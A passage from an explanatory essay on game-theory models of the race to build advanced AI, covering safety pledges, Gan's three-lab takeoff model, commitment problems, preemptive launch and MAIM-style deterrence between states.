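In a long race, that lost round hardly matters, because the prize is small compared with the profits from a million rounds and a team that cheats a conditionally safe rival gains an advantage only once. With the same speeds and no outside inspectors, conditional safety has the advantage over always cutting corners once the risk of disaster exceeds 25%. Unconditional safety has that advantage only when the risk exceeds 64%, because an unsafe rival can exploit it in every round. In an evolutionary model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the most common strategy also changes with the risk, from always unsafe when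 the maximum risk is 10% to conditionally safe when it is 90%.

Han and colleagues concluded that reciprocity can be enough in a long race even when monitoring is weak, but "monitoring" here refers only to inspectors who might catch an unsafe product and keep it off the market. The teams themselves always see what their rival did in the last round, and reciprocity wouldn't work if they couldn't.

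A race is short when the prize is large relative to ordinary profits, so beliefs about the prize matter as much as the amount of time involved. A company that earns steady money from its products and expects no decisive breakthrough is in a long race, but it enters a short one if it comes to believe that the next few models will settle who leads. Han and colleagues warned that advertising human-level AI as imminent could therefore speed up the race and reduce precautions.

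Larger groups make the short race worse. With five teams instead of two, the risk needed to stop unsafe behaviour from spreading rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe team can win the prize from all the safe ones. The risk above which everyone would be better off if all teams were safe stays at 33%.

In this model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. That might describe a product failure that ruins one company, but the disasters that worry Amodei and other AI leaders would also harm people outside the company.

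### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

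They also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A firm suffers from doom whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 4 to a firm, doom is worth −10, and five firms racing have a 40% chance of causing doom. Even the winner then has a negative expected payoff from reaching AGI, at 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6. But if the other four will race regardless and the risk stays at 40%, a firm that drops out expects −4, while one that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects about −3.5. Staying in is better for the firm unless its own participation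 adds more than about 4 percentage points to the risk.

Competitive pressure could explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a rule that also binds their rivals relieves the pressure to cut safety. But this behaviour doesn't prove that the firms are under such pressure. A firm that thinks the risk is small, or that its own participation makes the world safer, would also keep building and might also ask for rules.

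Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that a cautious public project could encourage private firms to be more careful. Both Armstrong and colleagues and this later work favour fewer competitors, but mergers concentrate control of powerful systems, which Katzke and Futerman considered a separate danger.

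### Three labs in an 18-month race

The most detailed attempt to estimate the size of these effects is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. It models the *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

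In Gan's model, the disaster is a catastrophic failure or loss of control caused by misaligned AI. The hazard rate combines the risk from using an AI system of a given capability with the risk from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both risks, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Slowing down means researchers know more when each new level arrives, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer at each level. In the main calibration, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

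Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they chose their speed together. Gan calls the first the *hazard externality*. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but a lab deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss. The second is the contest for commercial leadership. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win, and raising its own odds lowers its rivals' odds.

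If one of three racing labs delays by another month, its payoff comes a month later and is worth 0.25% less. The lab is also less likely to win the prize, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5%. In return, it gains a better chance of survival, but its delay reduces only the third of the industry's hazard that its own models cause. The delay is therefore worth it to the lab only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least three times the total loss of 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the labs slow down together, and their odds of winning don't change. Another month of delay then lowers each lab's expected payoff by only 0.25%, and each lab benefits from the whole cut in hazard. So the rule would keep slowing them until another month reduced the hazard by no more than 0.25%.

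| | Hazard cut needed to justify another month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, without the externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

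The common rule comes close to stopping capability research. The labs still reach the end of takeoff after 69 months because their computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Few governments or companies would accept that much delay. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% risk of disaster.

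The common rule also may not be best for society. Gan chooses it to maximise the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

### Why the two causes don't add up

Competition raises the probability of disaster from 6% to 75%. How much of this increase we attribute to the contest and how much to the externality depends on which we remove first.

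Removing both the contest and the externality lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, a gap of 69 points. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

This is because the two forces multiply each other. A racing lab's threshold of 8.3% is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), where the 3 comes from the externality and the 2.5% from the contest. The threshold falls to 0.75% without the contest and to 2.75% without the externality. Most of the racing comes from the combination, so no calculation can determine how much of it is due to each force. Gan reports 65%, the average over the two orders of removing them, but this is a convention for dividing the effect.

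Comparing what each remedy would do alone is more useful for policy. A scheme for sharing the prize would weaken the contest, and a rule that made each lab pay for the danger it imposes on the others would weaken the externality. In this calibration, ending the contest alone removes 63 percentage points of risk, and ending the externality alone removes 42. But if AI is less dangerous, with a 25% probability of disaster at full speed instead of 75%, removing the externality alone reduces risk more than removing the contest alone. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, so its average share falls to 44%.

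Adding labs also raises the risk of disaster in this model. Two labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% risk, and four or five would finish in under 15 months, with an 81% risk. Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the share of the industry's hazard that any one lab controls. Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Gan also normally holds the industry's total hazard at a given research share constant as labs join. If each lab carries a fixed hazard instead, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

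### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months are an input to the model that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the three companies and the 75% risk at full speed. The example also includes a regime in which assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the probability of disaster to about 40%. Gan assumed that this regime works like a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and used the 40% figure to calculate how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. The forecasters' figures are judgments about a scenario, and nobody has measured them.

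Gan assumed several other inputs, including the 50% and 5% shares for capability and safety research, a doubling of computing power every six months, and a prize worth half of everything the industry has at stake. Gan then set the strength of the contest at whatever level makes three racing labs choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. At that level, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. So the model can't provide independent evidence that the contest is strong. It supports the conditional claim that if labs race this hard despite this much danger, impatience and the externality are too weak to explain it and something else must be driving them.

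That inference fails when the danger is low. If the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and the externality are enough to push labs past the 50% share without any contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians below that threshold, at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that these are overall estimates, and that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. That is reasonable, but people who accept the survey figures without this adjustment can explain the race without assuming a prize for winning.

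The calibration also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff has the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month at a given level adds more exposure and delay is worth less. Then 50% isn't a stable choice at any contest strength, because a lab whose rivals chose it would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or going as fast as possible. But labs still race if the contest keeps the strength Gan found for an 18-month takeoff. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, they put everything except the safety share into capability research.

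The case for slowing down depends on safety research making progress with time. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to risk, and the racing labs would have no reason to do it, either on their own or under a common rule. Critics of a slowdown who doubt that extra months would produce useful safety work are therefore disputing the argument's most important assumption.

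### What one careful lab can achieve

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% by itself. Its rivals slow down, but only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of it comes from the careful lab no longer adding to the danger, since the risk would still fall to about 61% if its rivals didn't react.

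This cuts the careful lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. A milder sacrifice achieves a similar fraction of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If the lab goes down to 10%, its rivals settle at 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three adopted that limit.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, the rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times as large, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times as large, so a small slowdown has no effect on them. This qualifies a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in whose model competitors slow down when a firm credibly commits to going slower.

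The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't reciprocate as Han's conditionally safe teams do, or return to racing if a rival cheats. The model therefore shows how little a lab achieves by unconditional restraint, but not what it would achieve by offering to slow down for as long as the others did.

Requiring every lab to do more safety research reduces the risk much less without a common rule on speed. If all three must spend 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas adding a common rule on speed would bring it to 4%. Gan expects the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to do little to slow them, because it covers safety controls but not speed.

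A real lab couldn't abandon its customers so easily, because their payments help buy its chips. The model leaves out this revenue, and including it might restrain the labs or give them another reason to hurry. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks where the extra computing power for safety should come from. Taking it from customers, mostly at the start, reduces the risk from 75% to 51%. But the paper models a single lab under a regulator, so it includes no rival that could respond to the added safety by moving faster.

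### When sharing everything slows the race

Gan finds one other way to slow the labs to the pace a common rule would set, which is for every lab to publish all its capability findings at once. Publishing slows the labs because it removes both of the forces behind the race.

Sharing a frontier ends the contest because all three labs arrive together, so each wins the prize with a probability of one third whatever it does. It also ends the externality. When a lab had its own frontier, extra research brought its arrival forward by the full amount. Now its research is only a third of what moves the shared frontier, so the same effort brings its arrival forward by only a third as much but adds as much hazard as before. Each lab therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

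Real releases don't work like this. Gan points out that a lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, that labs hold back some of their research, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. A company can also release a model for anyone to download without explaining how to build the next one. Labs also have an incentive to stop sharing, because a lab that reads everyone else's findings and hides its own regains the advantage that sharing was supposed to remove.

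Partial sharing could make things worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is, and a release that lets followers mostly catch up shrinks that lead without ending the contest. Gan's hazard also covers only misaligned AI, so the result doesn't count the deliberate harm people could do with what the labs publish.

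## Why promises to slow down are hard to believe, and what can back them

The three labs in Gan's model would all do better under a common rule than in a race, but each could gain by breaking the rule once the others had slowed down. Where no authority can enforce a rule, rivals have to rely on promises. A promise can be worthless if the rival who makes it will be much stronger by the time it has to keep it. People usually doubt a rival's promise because they doubt its motives, but this problem can arise even between rivals who understand each other perfectly.

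### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

Suppose AI will bring two rivals a total of 100, of which 20 arrives now and 80 later. B has the leading project, and A can try to stop it now. The attempt reduces A's payoff by 10 and gives A a 50% chance of taking everything, so A can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 and B can expect 50. Because the attempt wastes 10, both would prefer a deal that gave A 45 and B 55.

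B can hand over the 20 that is available now, but it can only promise the other 25 from its later gains. By then, A's chance of stopping B will have fallen to 10%, and an attempt would be worth 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2. A will have no credible threat, so B will have no reason to keep its promise, even if the promise was sincere. A can count on at most 20 if it waits, so it acts now to get 40.

In Fearon's explanation of preventive war, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear that its rival will ever attack. The two sides in his model agree about their relative strength and know each other's motives, so better information would not prevent the war. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that better information can even bring war closer. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and moved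 towards war as it grew more confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

Powell also showed that a shift in power must exceed the bargaining surplus to wreck a deal. The surplus is what remains after each side receives what it could secure by force. In the example, B could secure 50 by force now or 80 later, and this shift of 30 exceeds the surplus of 10.

The deal would hold if A still had at least a 37.5% chance of stopping B later. A's threat at that point would be worth at least 20, so B would have to keep sharing and A could safely wait. The deal would also hold if B could guarantee that A would receive 20 of B's later gains.

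Slower growth by B can also prevent a fight. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake. In Powell's model, patient states are sure to fight if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If fighting would destroy a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Gradual progress in AI would allow a series of small bargains, but a sudden leap might not.

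Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A concession today makes the other side stronger, so it can demand more tomorrow. Advanced chips are a similar source of power in AI.

He found it in surprise attacks too, since a state that talks when it could strike gives its opponent the chance to strike first. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. If striking first adds 0.1 to the attacker's chance of winning, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so the range of possible deals shrinks from a width of 0.2 to a single point.

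Fearon compared states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play doesn't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. It wouldn't help AI developers either if the loser of one round could never compete again. But Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often rules out every deal by itself, and thought it more often made other obstacles worse. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it is significant, mainly because of commitment problems.

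### Launching early for fear of being beaten

A developer can also pre-empt a rival without attacking it, by launching its own system before that system is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states that could each launch AGI at any time. The longer they spend on safety research, the more likely the AI is to be safe, though each extra month helps less than the one before. The game ends when one state launches. That state pays a fixed cost and, if the AI is safe, takes nearly the whole prize. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

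Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 60, launching costs 10 and each state loses 100 in a disaster. The state that launches expects 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30. The state that lets its rival launch expects −50, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. So each would rather launch than let its rival launch, even though launching has a negative expected payoff.

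The expected cost of disaster is 50 in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Launching is better than being beaten whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but it is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster were twice as bad, the upper limit would rise to 220 and the lower limit would stay at 20. Tan concludes that a greater danger doesn't deter the race at all.

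That conclusion depends on Tan's assumption that if a state holds back, its rival will launch at the moment the state would have, with an equally unsafe system. Like Nicholson's memorandum about the Seistan railway, Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither side acts. Tan defends the omission by saying the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default.

Suppose instead that the states can launch only at the end of a round of safety work. If both hold back now, each has an even chance of being first next time. Waiting is then better than launching now if one more round raises the chance of a safe AI from 50% to about 58%. If the disaster is twice as bad, an increase to about 54% is enough. So the size of the disaster matters once there is time to learn something before the rival can launch. Whether a real rival is days or months from launching therefore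 matters more than the cancellation in Tan's equations.

Tan accepts part of this when discussing verification. If a state can confirm that its rival is far from launching, it can wait, even inside the suicide region. But near the end, proof that the rival is almost ready could prompt a rush to launch. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize would delay launching until the prize was worth 220, the point at which launching would benefit the two states jointly.

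The outlook in Tan's model is worst when developers trust themselves more than their rivals, as the heads of several AI companies have said they do. Suppose a developer gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. With the same costs, it would want to launch first for any prize worth more than zero, because launching first appears to lower the risk of disaster. The worse the disaster would be, the more reason the developer has to hurry. If both developers think this way, both speed up, even though at least one is wrong.

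For similar reasons, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would only make people take the possible harm more seriously. But a disaster would probably also make them less confident that their systems are safe. In the first example, cutting that confidence from 50% to 25% would raise the lower limit from 20 to 40, a real increase but small compared with the gap.

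Tan's two states are equals, and either may launch too early. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state that is behind will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it gambles for the lead by using the technology before it is safe. In such a race, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

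This differs from the contest model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a narrower gap always made the leader less safe. It also complicates the case for export controls, because keeping a hostile rival far behind may be safe, but keeping it only slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can tempt someone to deploy a technology that was previously too dangerous for anyone to use. Suppose a system with a 40% risk of disaster stays in the laboratory, where it harms nobody. If research cuts the risk to 10% and a state becomes willing to use the system, that creates a danger that didn't exist before. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit of the safety work.

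### Sanctions agreed in advance

Teams can back a promise by agreeing on a penalty before anyone has a reason to cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such agreements to the short race described earlier. Without them, unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below 78%, even though the teams would be better off if all were safe whenever the risk is above 33%.

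Punishing every unsafe team would help when the risk is between those two figures. Below 33%, though, it would penalise speed that benefits the teams, and regulators seldom know in advance how risky a new technology will be. Han and colleagues therefore let each team choose whether to sign a safety pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both teams sign, and only a team that signs and then breaks it is punished.

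Under most of the signing strategies, a team that signs works safely only if its opponent has signed too. A reckless team that refuses to sign therefore faces an opponent as reckless as itself, rather than a slow one it could easily beat to the whole prize. It can expect only half the prize, which it reaches 1.5 times as fast as if both teams worked safely but may lose in a disaster. Refusing is then better than signing only if the risk is below 33%, which is exactly when the teams as a group gain from speed. If the penalty is large enough to stop teams from signing in bad faith, a team acting in its own interest will make the right choice, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

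The penalty is a loss of speed. In the simulations, a team that breaks its pledge slows from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. If the other team does the punishing, it also loses speed, by 0.3 in one version and by 1 in another, which would bring it to a halt. Some teams keep the pledge but leave the punishing to others. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, and Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations. Whether a team or an institution did the punishing, pledges combined with punishment produced more safety than punishment alone in the range where safety was lacking.

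The freedom to refuse is harmless only because a disaster in this model ruins nobody except the team that caused it. If a disaster also harmed the public, two teams could both refuse to sign and impose a risk on people who had no say. A team that wrongly put the risk below 33% would also refuse, and its opponent would then race too. The punishment must also come before the cheat becomes too strong to punish. In the worked example, A would be too weak to punish B by the time B had a reason to cheat.

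Tan proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on the victim's strength. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before launching and lose it if it launched without a safety certificate. In Tan's formula, with the numbers used above, the prize that triggers a launch rises from 20 to 40 with a deposit of 20. A deposit of 200, twice each state's loss from the disaster, would raise it to 220, the point at which both states together would gain. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the losses from a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

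The scheme could work better than the formula suggests. The formula assumes the developer loses the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe, but in Tan's description the developer loses it for any uncertified launch. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 100 is enough in this example. Developers still couldn't afford that when the disaster is global ruin, but regulators could aim for it when the danger is a severe accident.

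Companies could use a custodian that answers to a court, but the United States and China would need one that neither could pressure. Even then, no deposit is likely to deter a government that expects to gain lasting dominance by breaking its promise. Tan recognises this problem, which is another reason to add a prize-sharing agreement.

### Paying for restraint with technology

Money is a weak inducement when the payer will later be strong enough to stop paying. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries instead of paying money. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can go back to racing, and what it has already learned helps keep that threat credible.

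A variation on the worked example shows how sharing knowledge can make B's promise believable when money alone can't. Suppose B gives A the 20 that is available now, plus know-how that keeps A's later chance of stopping B at 40% instead of letting it drop to 10%. This gives up some of B's future advantage and makes A's later threat worth 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 22, so B will have to concede that much even without a court to enforce the promise. A receives 42 in all and B keeps 58, compared with 40 and 50 if A acts now.

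According to *The IAEA Solution*, such a bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring by either side. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard far behind can't seriously threaten to resume racing, so the leader gains little from a deal, while a laggard that has nearly caught up has too good a chance of winning to accept one.

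American proposals to share the benefits of AI run into the same difficulty. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, such as giving other countries part of the profits, from power-sharing, which could include technology, national security capabilities or a say over how the United States uses its AI. It suggests that a state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may demand power-sharing. The state would have good reason to, since the United States could stop sharing profits once that programme had been dismantled. But leaders who want to win the race in order to dominate are unlikely to agree to share power.

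The nuclear precedent is disputed. Under the regime built around the International Atomic Energy Agency, countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports that most scholars and policymakers favour some kind of non-proliferation regime but disagree about whether this one has done more harm than good, and that critics object in particular to sharing the technology.

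With AI, it may be even harder to separate what a leader can safely share from what it wants its rival to give up. A medical system trained for one purpose would be fairly safe to hand over, but general methods for making models more capable would help the laggard build the technology it had promised not to build. The leader therefore has to offer something valuable enough to persuade the laggard to hold back, but that wouldn't help it rejoin the race faster.

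### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, proposes a harsher way to enforce restraint. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The national strategy it proposes, summarised in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, combines deterrence with non-proliferation and competitiveness. Its form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. If each state expects this, none has much to gain by trying.

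MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Tan argues that the AI race lacks this protection, because a state that lets its rival launch first is no safer for waiting and may be unable to retaliate. Under MAIM, states would act before the launch, while they still can.

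In the worked example, suppose A keeps its 50% chance of stopping B in the later period. An attempt will then be worth 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30 to A, so B must keep sharing and A has no need to act now. The deal therefore depends on B's project staying vulnerable. If B starts to protect the project, A's chance of stopping it will fall, which gives A a reason to attack before the protection is complete, so B's defenses could provoke an attack.

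Katzke and Futerman count such an attack among the dangers of racing, while supporters of MAIM hope the threat of one will keep the peace. Both may be right, since a threat that deters most of the time can still lead to war when it fails. The two views differ mainly on whether states can make the threat reliable.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into separate claims and examines the grounds for each. The case begins with a forecast that great powers will fear for their security and even their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors infer from this that states will use force to prevent it. It is a separate question whether the prospect of force would make the rival hold back. In the worked example, A has every reason to attack and does, but B could never make a credible offer that would have prevented the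 attack.

Deterrence also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe reliably than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A state might miss a project that is close to success, or attack one that was never a bid for dominance.

The more a state stands to lose by missing a real threat, the more likely it is to act on a false alarm. Suppose a strike always works and the attacker loses 20 by striking, including the expected losses from retaliation, but would lose 100 if a real bid for dominance succeeded. Striking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the bid is real exceeds 20%. A government that puts that chance at 25% should strike, although three out of four such strikes would hit a project that posed no such threat. False alarms also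 weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to refrain from a bid for dominance if it expects to be attacked anyway.

The nuclear doctrine has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is a distinct event, and everyone knows a state may respond to it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM has no equivalent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about AI that improves AI with little human involvement, but developers hand over research to AI gradually. The later a state draws the line, the more it risks acting too late. But if it draws the line early, it has to threaten force over what looks like ordinary research, and its rival may not believe the threat.

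*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares MAIM with an older proposal. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it. That plan assumes states can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM assumes much the same, and one successful strike may not be enough, because a damaged project still has its researchers and their knowledge.

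The older plan starts with an agreement that defines what counts as a violation. Under MAIM, as MIRI describes it, states limit their own AI development while threatening sabotage to make rivals do the same. A state that didn't limit its own development would undermine its threat, because a rival that complied would lose the race.

The risk of escalation also makes the threat of sabotage less credible. In the worked example, A acts only if its total losses from acting are below 30, since it can get 20 by waiting. If B can threaten retaliation that would raise those losses above 30, A will leave the project alone, and B will know it. Supporters of MAIM therefore need sabotage that is limited enough for a state to risk but harmful enough to make a bid for dominance pointless. Nuclear-armed states may disagree about where those limits are, and they would find out during a crisis.

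In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if nobody had named the policy. On this view, governments can't prevent such threats, but they can make them less dangerous.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would make sabotage less likely. It does less to show that MAIM would be stable, since the incentive to attack causes the preventive war in Fearon's model. The case for deterrence therefore rests mostly on the stabilising measures that the original strategy suggested: clarifying how each side would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections to separate acceptable projects from dangerous ones. Remote data centres would reduce deaths from a strike. Clear rules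 and inspections would address the problems of red lines and observability, but they need substantial cooperation between the states that are threatening each other.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied several of Gan's figures, made deterrence a key part of its strategy. It calls its version Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, and Hendrycks regards MAIM as the more general idea. If states tied the threat to an agreed limit on chips, a breach would be easier to recognise, because outsiders can count large data centres more easily than they can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. But the limit would become less useful as researchers found ways to do more with fewer chips, and states would have to keep renegotiating it while their relative power changed.

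## When rivals restrain each other without a contract

Deposits, shared technology and threats of sabotage can all enforce a promise. Rivals might also hold back without enforcement, because a disaster would end their own profits too. Fudenberg and Koh work out when that motive is strong enough. They find that in a wide range of cases the answer depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

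### Two firms and a moving safety line

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Each firm can change speed at any moment and sees its rival's progress as it happens. A firm gains one unit of capability for each unit of time it spends at full speed. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change.

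There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safe level. If it goes above that level, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate may grow with the distance above the safe level, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the leader's existing capability stays unsafe until research catches up.

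A firm with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* earns profit at the rate e^(*ax* − *by*). Profit rises at rate *a* with the firm's own progress and falls at rate *b* with its rival's (alpha and beta in the paper). Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs them nothing.

The two main patterns are racing, in which both firms go at full speed forever, and pacing, in which both rise with the safe level at speed *g* and never face danger. To compare them, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the safe level worth the same to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is the same at every distance above the safe level, the effective hazard equals it. The definition is needed when the hazard grows with distance.

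### The three regimes

A firm that slows from full speed to *g* gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*a*. If its rival also slows, the firm avoids losses of (1 − *g*)*b*, so its net sacrifice is only (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). These two amounts are the cutoffs between the regimes. When the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the danger is too small to justify even mutual restraint, and only racing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)*a*, only pacing is an equilibrium.

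If *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the firms discount future profit at a rate of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Profits grow at a rate of 0.5 when both firms pace, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 for each unit of current profit. Profits grow at a rate of 1 when both race, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard). The last payoff column gives the payoff to a firm that starts at the safe level, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. The firm paces until the rival catches up and then races too.

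| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Pace until a racing rival catches up, then race | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh don't say how long a unit of time is. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own racing raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10% a year, and the discount rate is 30% a year. The cutoffs are then hazard rates of 5% and 10% a year.

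The result for high hazards rules out only a plan of racing in every situation, since a firm that was ahead would do better to slow down for a while (0.322 against 0.313). Slowing down doesn't help a firm that is exactly level with a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader's capability determines the danger, so the firm would lose customers without reducing the danger, however high the hazard is. Tan found the same cancellation in the decision to launch early, where it also depends on the rival going ahead regardless.

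The result for low hazards also has a gap. Permanent pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff, because either firm could guarantee itself the racing payoff by speeding up. But Fudenberg and Koh's proof that the firms must race forever, with no partial or temporary restraint, requires the firms to be more impatient. At a hazard of 0.3, the proof requires a discount rate above 4.7, so it doesn't cover the example, where the rate is 3.

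### Why expectations decide the middle regime

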